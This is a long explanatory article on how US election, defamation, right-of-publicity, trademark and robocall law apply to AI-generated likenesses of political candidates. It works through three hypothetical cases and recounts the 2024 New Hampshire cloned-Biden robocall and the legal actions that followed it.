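# How impersonation law treats AI-generated likenesses of political candidates

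## What does it mean to impersonate a candidate with AI, and which kinds of law could apply?

A deepfake is a realistic image, video or voice recording, made or altered with artificial intelligence, that shows a person saying or doing something they did not. The name comes from a Reddit user who applied it in 2017 to pornography with real people's faces swapped in, according to the legal scholar Jennifer Rothman's *Reframing Deepfakes* (2026). Politicians soon became targets too, including Joe Biden, Barack Obama, the US senator Amy Klobuchar and the former British prime minister Rishi Sunak. Cloning a voice now takes only a short audio sample, according to *Deepfake Crackdowns*, and political candidates produce many recordings of their voices.

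Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, ran a detector over 187,778 posts from X, Bluesky and Reddit and classed 5.9% of the election-related images as deepfakes. Most were benign or had nothing to do with politics, and the harmful ones drew 0.1% of all views on X. Those figures cover posts by everyone, but campaigns also use AI. Goldin (2026), in *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms*, reported for the Associated Press that AI attack ads on rival candidates were not unusual in the American races, and that some were more obviously fake than others.

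A synthetic likeness is any AI-made or AI-altered image, video or voice that a viewer would take for a particular real person. The term includes likenesses the person commissioned, because an AI copy of a politician is not always false or unwelcome.

### Three wrongs under one word

Impersonating a candidate can mean using the candidate's face or voice without permission, misleading voters about what the candidate said, or falsely claiming to act for the candidate. Any of these can easily happen without the others, and a law written for one often doesn't cover the rest.

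Laws about consent treat the candidate as the injured party, because the candidate loses control of their own face and voice and may be humiliated even if nobody believes the fake. Under Tennessee's 2024 likeness statute, for example, a publisher is liable for knowingly using someone's voice or likeness without authorization, whether or not the audience is fooled. Laws about deception treat the public as the injured party, and Washington State's election law covers only media that a reasonable person would take for a real appearance, action or speech.

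Rothman mainly criticizes recent legislation for focusing on consent and neglecting deception. Most likeness laws would not apply if a candidate approved a fake of himself pulling a child from a flood, because the only person they protect agreed to it. Candidates can also consent to honest uses of AI likenesses. During Pakistan's 2024 election, for example, the team of Imran Khan, the jailed former prime minister, played an AI version of his voice at a virtual rally.

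A person can falsely claim to speak for a campaign without using anyone's likeness, for example by sending a letter on a rival's letterhead. The U.S. Code's *Fraudulent misrepresentation of campaign authority* (2021) bars candidates for federal office, and their employees and agents, from posing as speaking for another candidate or party on a matter damaging to that candidate or party. That clause doesn't cover a private person acting alone. Subsection (b), which FindLaw's *Fraudulent misrepresentation of campaign authority* gives in full, applies to everyone, but only prohibits posing as a campaign to solicit money.

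Deepfakes fit this last wrong awkwardly, because a faked speech looks like the candidate's own statement even when a rival's name appears at the end of the ad. Rebecca Green, who co-directs the election law program at William & Mary Law School, calls such material counterfeit campaign speech. It puts false words in the candidate's mouth, whereas an ordinary campaign lie is a false claim about the candidate. Green regards this as a form of fraud, which a narrow ban could constitutionally prohibit. Thayer, in *Defamation or Impersonation?*, argues that Congress and the courts should draw on both defamation and impersonation law. Green's analogy is most convincing when the audience cannot know that the candidate was not the speaker. It is weaker when the ad shows a sponsor's name and a label, though how much weaker depends on whether viewers notice them.

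### From developer to audience

Several parties are involved in making and spreading an AI impersonation that misleads voters. A developer trains the generative model. A deployer, often the same company, offers it to the public as a product. (The EU's AI Act instead calls the supplier a "provider" and uses "deployer" for whoever uses a system professionally.) The user, who might be a campaign consultant or a teenager, supplies the candidate's photograph or a clip of speech, writes the script and usually publishes the result. A telephone carrier or a platform (a service, such as a social network, that carries content made by others) delivers it to the audience, who may then pass it on.

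The user, the deployer and the developer know very different things. The user knows that the candidate never said the words. A deployer may have the request in its logs but often cannot tell from it whether the candidate agreed. The developer may have finished training the model before the candidate entered the race. An open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision, may have no deployer.

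Real incidents tend to involve several companies. *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)* (2026), a study of voice-cloning incidents, describes scammers who used tools from two firms, HeyGen and ElevenLabs, to make fake videos of female online creators. In another incident, several YouTube channels reportedly ran invented news segments in the voice and likeness of the Indian journalist Ravish Kumar. The study concludes that no single authority can deal with this sort of impersonation. That conclusion is based on reported cases, and the study did not measure enforcement, but it explains why lawmakers keep looking for someone in the chain of companies and users whom they can hold responsible.

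### Four families of law

Likeness and reputation law lets the person depicted sue. It includes defamation, which covers false statements that damage a reputation, and the right of publicity, which covers unauthorized use of a person's identity. Almost every American state recognizes the right of publicity in some form.

Fraud and impersonation offences punish people who deceive others to gain something or cause harm, or who pose as somebody else. They include the federal provision on campaign authority and the online impersonation statutes of states such as California and Oklahoma.

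Channel rules govern a means of communication, largely regardless of what the speaker says. The federal restrictions on automated phone calls matter most for candidates, because regulators turned to them after calls using a cloned Biden voice discouraged New Hampshire Democrats from voting in January 2024.

Election deepfake laws are the newest kind of law that could apply. The Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral, state lawmakers struggle* (2026) reports a count of 31 states with such laws by June 2026. They typically cover materially deceptive content, meaning content realistic enough to give a reasonable viewer a false belief about what a candidate said or did. Many apply only in an election window, a set period before the vote that is usually 60 to 120 days, according to WashU Law's *Regulating AI in Political Media*. Disclosure laws allow the content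 if it is labeled, while prohibition laws, such as Maryland's, ban it even with a label.

### Speech, platforms and injunctions in US law

The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars government from abridging the freedom of speech, and it protects political speech most strongly. Because it binds only public authorities, a social network or an AI company may refuse to carry or make a deepfake for any reason, but a state must justify punishing people for deepfakes.

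That protection covers many false statements. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a statute that made it a crime to lie about holding the Congressional Medal of Honor. Four justices reasoned that speech does not lose protection merely because it is false. Perjury is punishable because it corrupts the courts, and fraud and defamation because they cause a legally recognized injury. The justices also distinguished laws against impersonating a government officer, but those laws are of limited help here because a challenger for office is not yet a government officer.

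A law that restricts protected speech because of its content must survive strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling interest and pursue it by the least restrictive means. In August 2026, the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for seven Midwestern and Southern states, applied that test to a Minnesota ban on knowingly false statements intended to stop people voting, in *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Ellison* (2026). The plaintiffs wanted to keep arguing that felons still under supervision could not lawfully vote. The judges accepted that protecting voters from confusion may be a compelling interest, but found the law badly fitted to it. Minnesota had contact details for every felon on supervision and could have told them the correct rule by phone, text or email. The law also allowed some falsehoods, such as an advertisement telling 16-year-olds they could vote.

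The judges also explained that the ban was not a fraud law, because fraud requires that a listener rely on the lie to their detriment, while the Minnesota statute required only that the speaker know the statement was false and intend the harm. The free-speech group FIRE argues from such doctrine that existing deepfake laws are very unlikely to pass strict scrutiny and that fraud and defamation law address the problem better.

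Defamation law has its own constitutional limit. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a public official who sues over a statement about official conduct must prove actual malice, meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Courts hold candidates to the same standard. One commentary, *Deepfakes policy implications of the first amendment right of publicity* (2025), argues that deepfakes make actual malice easier to prove, since whoever alters a video frame by frame knows that the events did not happen. This is persuasive about the maker, but someone who forwards the clip believing it to be real lacks that knowledge, and a maker who labelled the clip can respond that it was not presented as fact.

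The same reasoning protects satire. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the preacher Jerry Falwell could not collect damages for emotional distress over a crude mock advertisement about him. To collect such damages, a public figure has to show a false statement of fact made with actual malice, and no reasonable reader would have taken the advertisement as fact.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of content that others supplied, so a candidate can usually sue the person who posted a fake but not the platform that carried it. Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019* records that in August 2025 a federal judge, John Mendez, relied on Section 230 to stop California from enforcing AB 2655 against X and the video site Rumble. That law required large platforms to block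 or label election deepfakes. Section 230 has an exception for intellectual property, and appeals courts disagree about whether it covers right-of-publicity claims. Rothman cites the Third Circuit, which let such a claim against Facebook proceed, and the Ninth Circuit, which has held that Section 230 blocks them.

Courts can block these laws with a preliminary or a permanent injunction. A preliminary injunction pauses enforcement while the case goes on. The judge weighs the challenger's chance of winning, the irreparable harm the challenger would suffer in the meantime, the harm a pause would do to the other side, and the public interest. The record is thin at that stage, and the Eighth Circuit called the prediction of who will win "an educated guess about the outcome of the case". That prediction does not bind either side at trial, and the Minnesota decision was made at this provisional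 stage. A permanent injunction follows a final judgment on the merits, though the loser can appeal. In California, Judge Mendez provisionally blocked most of AB 2839, which banned the knowing distribution of certain deceptive election material, on 2 October 2024. He permanently blocked all of it on 29 August 2025, and the state appealed the next month.

### Three test cases

Three invented cases show how these wrongs and rules combine.

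In case A, on the evening before a primary, several thousand voters get a phone call in which a candidate's voice tells them that the vote has moved to Thursday. A consultant working for a rival uploaded a clip of the candidate to a commercial voice-cloning service, typed the script and paid a calling firm to dial. The consultant has used the candidate's voice without consent, deceived voters and claimed the candidate's authority. After the Eighth Circuit's ruling, a prosecutor in Minnesota would have difficulty using a statute against false voting information, because the judges found no historic category of unprotected speech that covers false statements about voting. A respectable contrary view, from a brief quoted on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, is that narrow bans on "easily verifiable" falsehoods raise fewer concerns. The date of a primary is far easier to check than the Minnesota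 dispute over what the state constitution means. The telephone rules avoid much of this argument because they do not depend on the message being false.

Case B is an attack ad. Three weeks before a general election, the opponent's campaign buys airtime for a thirty-second AI-generated video in which the candidate appears to admit to taking a bribe, as if filmed by a hidden camera. The footage is convincing. Small grey type along the bottom reads "AI-generated", and the opponent's name appears at the end. Nobody asked the candidate's permission. Whether the ad deceives voters depends on the label, and so does much of the legal analysis. The label may satisfy a disclosure law but would make no difference under a prohibition law. In a defamation suit, the candidate could easily show that the campaign knew the confession was invented, but it would be harder to show that a labelled ad claims the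 confession took place.

In case C, a private citizen with a few hundred followers uses a video app to show the candidate on a throne of parking tickets, singing about how much he loves fines, and posts it with a caption calling it a parody. The candidate did not consent here either, but no sensible viewer is misled and nobody claims to speak for the campaign. The nearest real example is a 2024 video with a faked Kamala Harris voice-over, which its maker, Christopher Kohls, had labelled as parody. According to MTSU's *Political Deepfakes and Elections*, Elon Musk reposted it without the disclaimer and it drew more than 129 million views. A parody can therefore reach most of its audience without its original label, which a stranger may have removed.

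## Do the older laws on impersonation, defamation and likeness cover a faked candidate?

Several laws that predate generative AI may apply when someone fakes a candidate's face or voice. Each requires a prosecutor or the candidate to prove a set of facts, called elements, and the case fails if one is missing. The missing element often concerns the maker (whom they work for, whether they wanted money, whether they put their name to the fake) and has little to do with how convincing the fake is.

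### The federal ban on posing as another campaign

The closest federal provision is section 30124 of title 52 of the U.S. Code, part of the Federal Election Campaign Act, the main law on campaign money in races for Congress and the presidency. Subsection (a) bars federal candidates and their employees or agents from fraudulently presenting themselves as acting for another candidate or party on a matter that damages that candidate or party. Subsection (b) applies to everyone, but only when the aim is to solicit money.

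Suppose an independent political group with no ties to any campaign releases a fake video of a Senate candidate confessing to a crime, and does not ask for donations. Subsection (a) does not apply because the group is neither a candidate nor a candidate's agent, and subsection (b) does not apply because the group did not ask for money. The same would be true of a teenager or a foreign intelligence service, and probably of a party committee. In March 2026 the Senate Republicans' campaign arm released an ad in which an AI-generated James Talarico, the Democratic nominee in Texas, reads his own past tweets, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate GOP uses James Talarico’s words against him with deepfake attack ad* (2026). A party committee is not a candidate, so subsection (a) could apply only if the committee had acted as a candidate's agent.

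A rival candidate who makes the fake meets the first element but usually not the second. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), the six-member agency that enforces the Act, has long focused much more on who appears to have sent a message than on whether the message is true. The *Concurring Statement of Chairman Sean J. Cooksey* (2024) collects the precedents. In a 2000 House race in California, the campaign of Republican Gloria Matta Tuchman mailed a letter attacking her Democratic opponent under the letterhead and return address of the Orange County Democrats. Only very small print on the back flap of the envelope identified the true sender, and the FEC found reason to believe that the campaign had broken the law. The agency saw no violation in a 1993 Republican mailer that attributed invented statements to a candidate, because a disclaimer identified the real source. In 2014 it also found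 no violation in a website that attacked a candidate named Aanestad, because the site did not suggest that Aanestad had made it.

A 2026 example shows how much these precedents leave out. *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats* (Walker, 2026) reported that Derrick Van Orden, a Republican congressman from Wisconsin, posted an AI-generated clip of his Democratic opponent, Rebecca Cooke, saying she wanted to "take advantage of as much corruption as possible". Van Orden is a federal candidate and the clip was plainly meant to damage Cooke. But he posted it from his own account, so on the FEC's reading he never claimed to speak for her. Green's idea of counterfeit campaign speech supports the opposite reading, since a viewer who finds a copy elsewhere sees only Cooke, apparently speaking for herself. No FEC precedent adopts that view.

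The third element is also narrower than it sounds, because the FEC takes "damaging" communications to mean those intended to suppress votes for the impersonated candidate.

The statute works best against fundraising fakes. In 2010 a federal court in Texas held that the founder of the Republican Victory Committee had violated subsection (b) by presenting it as an official arm of the Republican Party while it raised nearly $50,000. That ruling would easily cover a cloned candidate's voice asking for donations to a stranger's account. But a 2013 FEC draft noted that neither subsection applies to someone who poses as a union's political fund or as an organization that does not exist.

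The FEC has asked Congress to fix some of this by extending subsection (a) from candidates and their agents to any person, according to the law firm Bricker's summary, *FEC issues 2015 legislative recommendations*. In July 2026, Senator Adam Schiff and Representative Ro Khanna reintroduced the AI Ads Act, which would make that change, cover fictitious committees, and drop the requirement that the matter be damaging, according to Schiff's office (*Sen. Schiff, Rep. Khanna Reintroduce Landmark Bill*, 2026).

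### The FEC's 2024 decision and its missing quorum

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, thought the agency could do more without waiting for Congress. The commissioners split 3–3 on its first request in June 2023, as Roll Call's *FEC deadlocks on whether to govern deepfake campaign ads* (2023) reported. The group filed again in July, and the commissioners voted unanimously to ask for public comment. They received more than 2,000 comments.

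Public Citizen's petition asked for a rule that subsection (a) applies when candidates or their agents misrepresent other candidates through deliberately false AI content without a clear disclosure. The statute forbids a candidate to misrepresent himself as acting for a rival, and most of the disagreement is over whether those words can cover misrepresenting the rival.

Both sides used the same example, described in The Regulatory Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Campaigns* (2024). Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign had shared AI-generated images of Donald Trump hugging Anthony Fauci, the former government infectious-disease official whom many Republicans dislike. Public Citizen cited the images as proof that federal candidates were already using deepfakes. The Republican National Committee replied that the DeSantis campaign had never claimed to act for Trump, so it had impersonated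 nobody. The Institute for Free Speech, an advocacy group, added that regulators would need a lot of context to decide that a hug was damaging. Public Citizen would have exempted parody and ads that disclosed the use of AI. It conceded that the law's "narrow reach" meant a rule would not solve the whole problem, but called it "a very important first step".

On 19 September 2024 the FEC declined to open a rulemaking, which could have produced binding regulations, and instead adopted an interpretive rule. Its *Commission approves Notification of Disposition, Interpretive Rule on artificial intelligence* (2024) explains that the ban on fraudulent misrepresentation is "technology neutral", meaning it applies to AI-assisted media as it does to forged signatures or altered documents. The interpretive rule states that it binds neither the commission nor the public. It also leaves open whether a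 deepfake of an opponent is a fraudulent misrepresentation, the question Public Citizen had asked.

Cooksey gave four reasons for refusing: the statute gave the agency no authority, the agency had no technical expertise, campaigns used AI too little to justify a rule, and a court would probably strike one down under the First Amendment. His point about authority is the hardest to answer, given Public Citizen's own concession about outside groups. His point about scarce use is weaker now, since AI attack ads were common by the 2026 midterms. Two Democratic commissioners welcomed a bipartisan "small piece of the puzzle" and hoped Congress would do more (*Statement of Commissioners Dara Lindenbaum and Shana M. Broussard on Interpretive Rule*, 2024). Their fellow Democrat Ellen Weintraub accepted that the statute was limited, but argued that the agency could still have settled practical matters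 such as what a disclaimer does for the sender, according to The Regulatory Review.

Leaving those matters to case-by-case decisions works only if the FEC can decide cases. By September 2024 it had considered no enforcement matter involving AI, according to Cooksey, and it lost its quorum about seven months later. No decision from the months in between applying section 30124 to a deepfake is publicly known. The FEC (2026) told a federal court in April that it had been unable to act since 1 May 2025. Throughout the 2026 campaign it had two commissioners, both Democrats, and the law requires four for any enforcement decision. It still received complaints. Washington Examiner's *NRSC refers challenger Dan Sullivan to FEC over campaign ‘scheme’* (2026) reported that in June 2026 Senate Republicans asked the FEC to investigate Dan Sullivan, an Alaska candidate challenging the incumbent senator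 of the same name. That complaint doesn't involve AI, but it does accuse a candidate of misleading voters about identity, and it too had to wait for a decision.

The FEC has a backlog of more than 300 cases, nearly a third of them close to the five-year limit for seeking penalties, according to Greenwood (2026) in *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*. The Senate was due to vote on two Republican nominees on 7 December 2026, and Greenwood (2026), in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*, expected them to be confirmed. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, core decisions need four votes, so a commission of two Democrats and two Republicans would have to be unanimous. NOTUS's *Trump Put the FEC on Ice; Its Return Remains an Open Question* called it plausible that some 2026 disputes would not be decided until 2029 or later. The Justice Department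 can still prosecute criminal violations without an FEC quorum, according to the Congressional Research Service, but a knowing and willful violation is harder to prove than a civil one.

### State offences of impersonation

State criminal law is less tied to campaigns. California's online impersonation statute, section 528.5 of its penal code, punishes anyone who knowingly and without consent "credibly impersonates" a real person, including a candidate, by electronic means in order to harm, intimidate, threaten or defraud. But the statute has its own version of federal law's sender problem, because an impersonation is credible only if someone would reasonably believe that the defendant *was* the person. A fake account in a candidate's name that posts a cloned voice message would qualify. A deepfake on the maker's own account probably would not, because viewers may believe the video and still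 know that somebody else posted it.

New York's criminal impersonation law requires that the offender act in the assumed character with intent to gain a benefit, or to injure or defraud. In *People v. Golb* (2014), the state's highest court applied it to a man who sent emails in the names of scholars who disagreed with his father about the Dead Sea Scrolls. The court upheld several convictions and accepted that harm to reputation can count as injury. It also required real harm, which makes the offence a poor fit for mockery.

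A few states have offences aimed at elections. New Hampshire makes it a crime to impersonate a candidate, but a jury acquitted the consultant behind the fake Biden calls of that offence in June 2025. A broader Texas law made it a crime to misrepresent the true source of a campaign message with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. The Texas Court of Criminal Appeals struck it down in *Ex parte Stafford* (2024) because it failed strict scrutiny. The decision suggests that a ban on lying about the speaker is not necessarily safer from constitutional challenge than a ban on lying about the facts. Laws that require an intent to defraud, or a concrete injury, are more likely to be upheld.

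### Defamation

Cooksey described a fake of an opponent as "more akin to defamation", and he has a point about case B, the invented bribe confession. The candidate must show that a false statement of fact about him was published to others and harmed his reputation. Because he is a public figure, he must also prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence. A realistic video clearly identifies him, a confession to bribery would badly damage his reputation, and the campaign that ordered the footage knew he never confessed.

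The label complicates the claim. A court would ask whether viewers of a thirty-second ad notice small grey type, and whether a labelled scene still implies that the candidate takes bribes. An ad can imply corruption without asserting that the confession happened, so the candidate might plead the implied charge as well as the staged scene. For the implied charge, he would have to prove that the campaign knew it was false or seriously doubted that it was true, which is harder than proving that the campaign knew the footage was artificial.

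Truth also protects some deepfakes from defamation claims. In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), the psychoanalyst Jeffrey Masson sued over quotations that he said a journalist had invented. The Supreme Court held that deliberately altering someone's words is not enough to prove knowing falsehood unless the alteration materially changes the meaning. The words in the Talarico ad come from tweets he wrote, although he never read them aloud on camera. He would therefore have to argue that the delivery or the selection changed what they meant.

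Case A, the cloned voice announcing the wrong voting day, is a weak defamation case for a different reason. The statement is false and the caller knew it, but few people think less of a candidate for getting a date wrong. The harm falls on voters, who have no defamation claim.

Timing is the other weakness. American courts almost never order a speaker to stop an alleged libel before trial, because such an order is a prior restraint. A television station may also have to carry the ad in case B. Federal law forbids broadcasters to censor an ad in which a legally qualified candidate appears, and in *Farmers Union v. WDAY* (1959) the Supreme Court made stations immune from libel suits over such ads. So if the opponent's voice or picture appears in the spot, the station is legally safer running it than cutting it. Winning damages can take years. Roy Moore, who lost a 2017 Senate race in Alabama,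 sued a Democratic group over an attack ad and won $8.2 million from a jury in August 2022, but a federal appeals court later threw out the award because he had not proved actual malice.

### False light

False light is a privacy claim for people whom a publication portrays falsely in a way that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. The plaintiff need not show a damaged reputation, so a candidate could use it against a fake that embarrasses him without accusing him of anything, such as an invented scene of him weeping at a parent's deathbed. In *Cantrell v. Forest City Publishing* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld a jury's award to a widow after a reporter described her face and manner as though he had met her, when she had not been at home. The case is a useful precedent because a deepfake similarly invents a person's presence.

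When a false light claim involves a matter of public interest, the candidate must again prove that the falsehood was knowing or reckless, which will often be true of a fake. A bigger obstacle is that the high courts of several states, including Texas and North Carolina, refuse to recognize the claim, partly because it overlaps with defamation. Talarico could not bring it in Texas. Neither could Jessica Bichler in North Carolina, where she was a Democratic candidate for the state senate and in August 2026 sent her opponent a cease-and-desist letter over AI-generated ads. Walker notes that North Carolina has no law against AI in campaign ads either.

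### The right of publicity and its political exceptions

The right of publicity seems the natural claim for a candidate whose face was used without permission. Typically the candidate must show that the defendant used his identity without consent and to the defendant's advantage. He need not prove that anyone believed the fake, so the argument about labels does not arise. The right also covers voice cloning. In *Midler v. Ford* (1988), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, let the singer Bette Midler sue over a soundalike in a car commercial.

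Legislatures wrote these laws mostly for commerce, though, and many exempt politics. California's section 3344 covers the use of a name, voice or likeness on products or in advertising them. It requires no consent for uses in connection with news, public affairs or "any political campaign". Under that wording, cases A and B both fall outside the statute. New York's older privacy law applies only to advertising and trade. The comedian Pat Paulsen ran a mock campaign for president in 1968 and tried to stop a company from selling posters of him. A New York court refused to block the sales, treating his picture as a matter of public interest even though his candidacy was a joke.

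Tennessee's 2024 statute is broader, since liability does not depend on selling anything. It still exempts news, comment, criticism, satire and parody to the extent that the First Amendment protects them. It also exempts portraying a person as himself in an audiovisual work, but not if the work deliberately creates the false impression of an authentic recording. That limit is close to the statutory definition of materially deceptive content, and a candidate with a case like B would rely on it. The campaign would answer that an attack ad is criticism. The proposed federal NO FAKES Act would give everyone a national right over digital copies of their voice and likeness, but sponsors of the 2024 House bill did not expect it to pass that year. (Likeness suits against the companies that make the tools raise separate questions.)

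### False endorsement under the Lanham Act

The Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, allows suits over false suggestions that a person endorses or is affiliated with something. In *Waits v. Frito-Lay* (1992), the singer Tom Waits won damages over a corn chip commercial that imitated his voice. A candidate could make the same claim over a cloned voice that appears to endorse a rival.

The phrase "in connection with any goods or services" is the obstacle, because a campaign sells neither in the ordinary sense. In *Radiance Foundation v. NAACP* (2015), the Fourth Circuit, another federal appeals court, refused to apply the Act to an article attacking the civil rights group because the critic's use of its name was too loosely connected to anything being offered. Other judges have read the phrase more broadly. During the 2008 presidential campaign, the singer Jackson Browne sued John McCain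 and the Republican Party for using his song in an ad against Barack Obama. A federal court in California let his false endorsement claim proceed and rejected the argument that the Act does not cover political speech. The ruling came in February 2009, three months after the election, and the parties settled that summer. The Act is much more promising against a fake that sells T-shirts or collects money in the candidate's voice, and a judge can grant a preliminary injunction within weeks.

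### Posing as an official or a business

Section 912 of title 18 of the U.S. Code makes it a crime, punishable by up to three years in prison, to falsely pretend to be an officer or employee of the United States and act in that role or obtain something of value by it. The law covers impersonating members of Congress. In *Lamar v. United States* (1916), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of David Lamar, a Wall Street speculator who had telephoned a lawyer pretending to be Congressman A. Mitchell Palmer, a kind of impersonation that voice cloning now makes more convincing.

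The section still leaves out most election fakes. It does not cover imitating a challenger, who holds no federal office. A caller who imitates a senator asking for votes is copying the senator as a candidate and may not be pretending to exercise any official power. An ad like the one in case B shows viewers an officeholder, but nobody is pretending in person to be him.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, has a civil impersonation rule, in force since April 2024. It forbids falsely posing as a government body or a business, or as one of their officers, in or affecting commerce. The rule would cover a scammer who uses a fake senator to sell a government grant. A private individual running for office is neither a government nor a business, and most campaign messages are not commerce. A campaign committee might argue that it counts as a business because the rule's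 definition includes nonprofit organizations, but that argument would be new. In February 2024 the FTC proposed adding the impersonation of individuals, but the rule took effect without that addition. Only the FTC can bring a case under the rule, so the candidate would have to wait for the agency to act.

### The three cases under the older laws

The table assumes that the candidates in all three cases are running for federal office.

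| Law | Case A: cloned-voice call with the wrong voting day | Case B: labelled ad with an invented bribe confession | Case C: captioned parody by a private citizen | Likely remedy, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 30124 | Good fit if the consultant acted as the rival's agent | Poor fit, because the ad names its real sponsor | No | Civil penalty, probably years after the vote |
| State impersonation offences | Possible, depending on the state's wording | Doubtful, for the same reason as above | No | Criminal trial, months or years after the vote |
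| Defamation | Weak, because a wrong date barely hurts reputation | Best claim, with the label as the main defence | No, because it asserts no fact | Damages, usually years later; an order before the vote is very unlikely |
| False light | Possible in states that recognize it | Possible in those states, with the same defence | No | As for defamation |
| Right of publicity | Outside California's statute; arguable in Tennessee | Outside California's statute; arguable in Tennessee | Very unlikely, because parody is protected | Injunction possible within weeks, damages later |
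| Lanham Act | Unlikely, since nothing is for sale | Unlikely in most courts | No | Injunction possible within weeks, if the claim fits at all |
| Section 912 | Only if the candidate is a federal officer and the caller acts in that role | No | No | Criminal trial, after the vote |
| FTC rule | Probably not | No | No | Civil penalties or refunds, after the vote |

Case A is closest to what lawmakers had in mind when they wrote the federal ban, but no remedy in the table could arrive before the polls open the next morning. The three weeks in case B are long enough for a judge to hear an emergency motion, but the best claim there is defamation, and judges rarely grant emergency motions in defamation cases. Correcting a fake quickly by other means does not always help. Cooksey mentions a doctored photograph that Senator Joseph McCarthy's staff circulated before the 1950 election, which seemed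 to show Senator Millard Tydings talking with Earl Browder, the former leader of the American Communist Party. People quickly recognized it as a composite. Tydings still lost, though nobody can say how much the photograph contributed.

Candidates in 2026 have therefore mostly begun with lawyers' letters, which are cheap and quick to send but can't force the recipient to do anything. Cooke's lawyers sent one to Van Orden about five weeks before the election. He replied with an AI-generated video of a duck in a Democratic Socialists of America T-shirt yelling "cease and desist".

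## What happened after the fake Biden robocall in New Hampshire?

On the evening of 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters answered an automated call and heard what sounded like President Biden telling them not to vote that week. This is the real event most similar to case A. A federal regulator, a state jury and a federal judge have since ruled on the conduct of Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the call, but as of December 2026 he was not known to have paid anything.

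### The call and the firms that carried it

Most of the detail comes from the *Forfeiture Order* (2024) of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone and broadcast services and is separate from the FEC. Kramer gave investigators a recorded interview, and they obtained his emails and payment records.

Kramer, who says he has worked on campaigns in 38 states, wrote the script himself. In it, the fake Biden complained that Republicans were pushing Democrats to vote in the Republican primary, then said "What a bunch of malarkey". Kramer chose "malarkey", a favourite word of Biden's, because it "gets people's attention". The central line, "It's important that you save your vote for the November election", falsely implied that people who voted in the primary could not vote in the general election.

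At 8:57 on Saturday morning, Kramer emailed the script to an acquaintance, a New Orleans street magician who knew how to use AI tools. The magician ran it through ElevenLabs's voice-cloning software and, according to the email timestamps, returned two finished versions 76 minutes later. Kramer's father sent the magician $150 through Venmo. Pindrop, a company that analyses call audio, also concluded that ElevenLabs's software had produced the voice.

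Kramer also chose carefully which number would appear on voters' phones. He wanted a New Hampshire area code, because people are more likely to answer a local call, and a number linked to the campaign for Biden. The president had stayed off the ballot, so his supporters were asking Democrats to write in his name. Kramer searched campaign finance filings, found the treasurer of a committee running that effort, and used her personal mobile number. The League of Women Voters, a voting rights group that later sued Kramer, identifies her as Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party.

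Kramer then hired Voice Broadcasting, which plays recorded messages to lists of phone numbers, and sent it a list of likely Democratic voters. Voice Broadcasting used the equipment of Life Corporation, a company under the same ownership. Life passed some of the calls to Lingo Telecom, the first telephone company to carry them. With Kramer's permission, Voice Broadcasting added a closing sentence in a different voice, inviting people to call Sullivan's number if they wanted no more calls. By 7:12 that evening, it had placed 9,581 calls.

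A stranger called Sullivan at about 6:17 p.m. Ten more had called by eight o'clock, while she was out to dinner, and one woman said she had just heard from President Biden. Sullivan went home and spent that night and the next day correcting the message for as many people as she could. On Monday morning she reported the calls to the state attorney general.

An industry group that traces illegal robocalls pointed investigators to Lingo, and Lingo pointed them to Life, although Kramer had told the magician that nobody could trace a call sent under a false number. Life identified Kramer as the client in a subpoena response dated 7 February. The magician went public on 23 February, and Kramer admitted his role three days later. He said he had acted for nobody else and wanted to show how dangerous unregulated AI was. He had done ballot work for Dean Phillips, a congressman who was challenging Biden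 for the nomination, but the Phillips campaign denied any part in the calls. Without proof that Kramer was acting as Phillips's agent, the federal ban on posing as another campaign did not apply to him.

### The FCC's ruling on AI voices

The FCC first responded with a general ruling. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA), a 1991 statute on unwanted calls, requires consent before calling a home with an "artificial or prerecorded voice", unless an exemption applies. *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), released on 8 February, confirmed that AI-generated voices count as artificial.

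A client alert from the law firm Wiley, *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024), pointed out that AI robocalls remain legal under the same restrictions as other artificial or prerecorded calls, although news reports and press releases described the FCC's ruling as a ban. A campaign may use a clone of its own candidate's voice to call supporters who have agreed to such calls.

The ruling made little difference to Kramer's legal position. His message was a recording, so the word "prerecorded" already covered it, whether the voice came from a machine or a human mimic. The ruling matters more for software that composes its side of a conversation during the call, because there is no recording.

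The FCC's ruling also carries less weight in court than it did when the agency issued it. The Hobbs Act, a federal statute, sends challenges to agency orders to the appeals courts, so many trial judges had treated the FCC's readings of the TCPA as binding. In June 2025 the Supreme Court rejected that view, six to three, in McLaughlin v. McKesson, a dispute about faxed advertisements. Trial judges must now interpret the TCPA themselves, giving the agency's view "appropriate respect", according to SCOTUSblog's *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corporation* (2025). The National Consumer Law Center's *Supreme Court TCPA Ruling Restricts FCC's Power* (2025) called this a fundamental change in how courts treat FCC orders.

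A defendant in a TCPA case can therefore argue that an AI voice is not "artificial". The argument looks weak for a cloned voice, since a computer-generated voice is artificial in the ordinary sense of the word. But each judge must decide the question independently, and two courts could disagree about a conversational AI system.

In September 2024 the FCC proposed going further in *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls* (2024). Jessica Rosenworcel, then the agency's chair, said callers would have to disclose an AI-generated voice at the start of the call. The agency was still working on AI rules when Donald Trump won the presidency that November, and it has since shown signs of preferring looser regulation, according to AP's *Political consultant defies court order in lawsuit over AI robocalls*.

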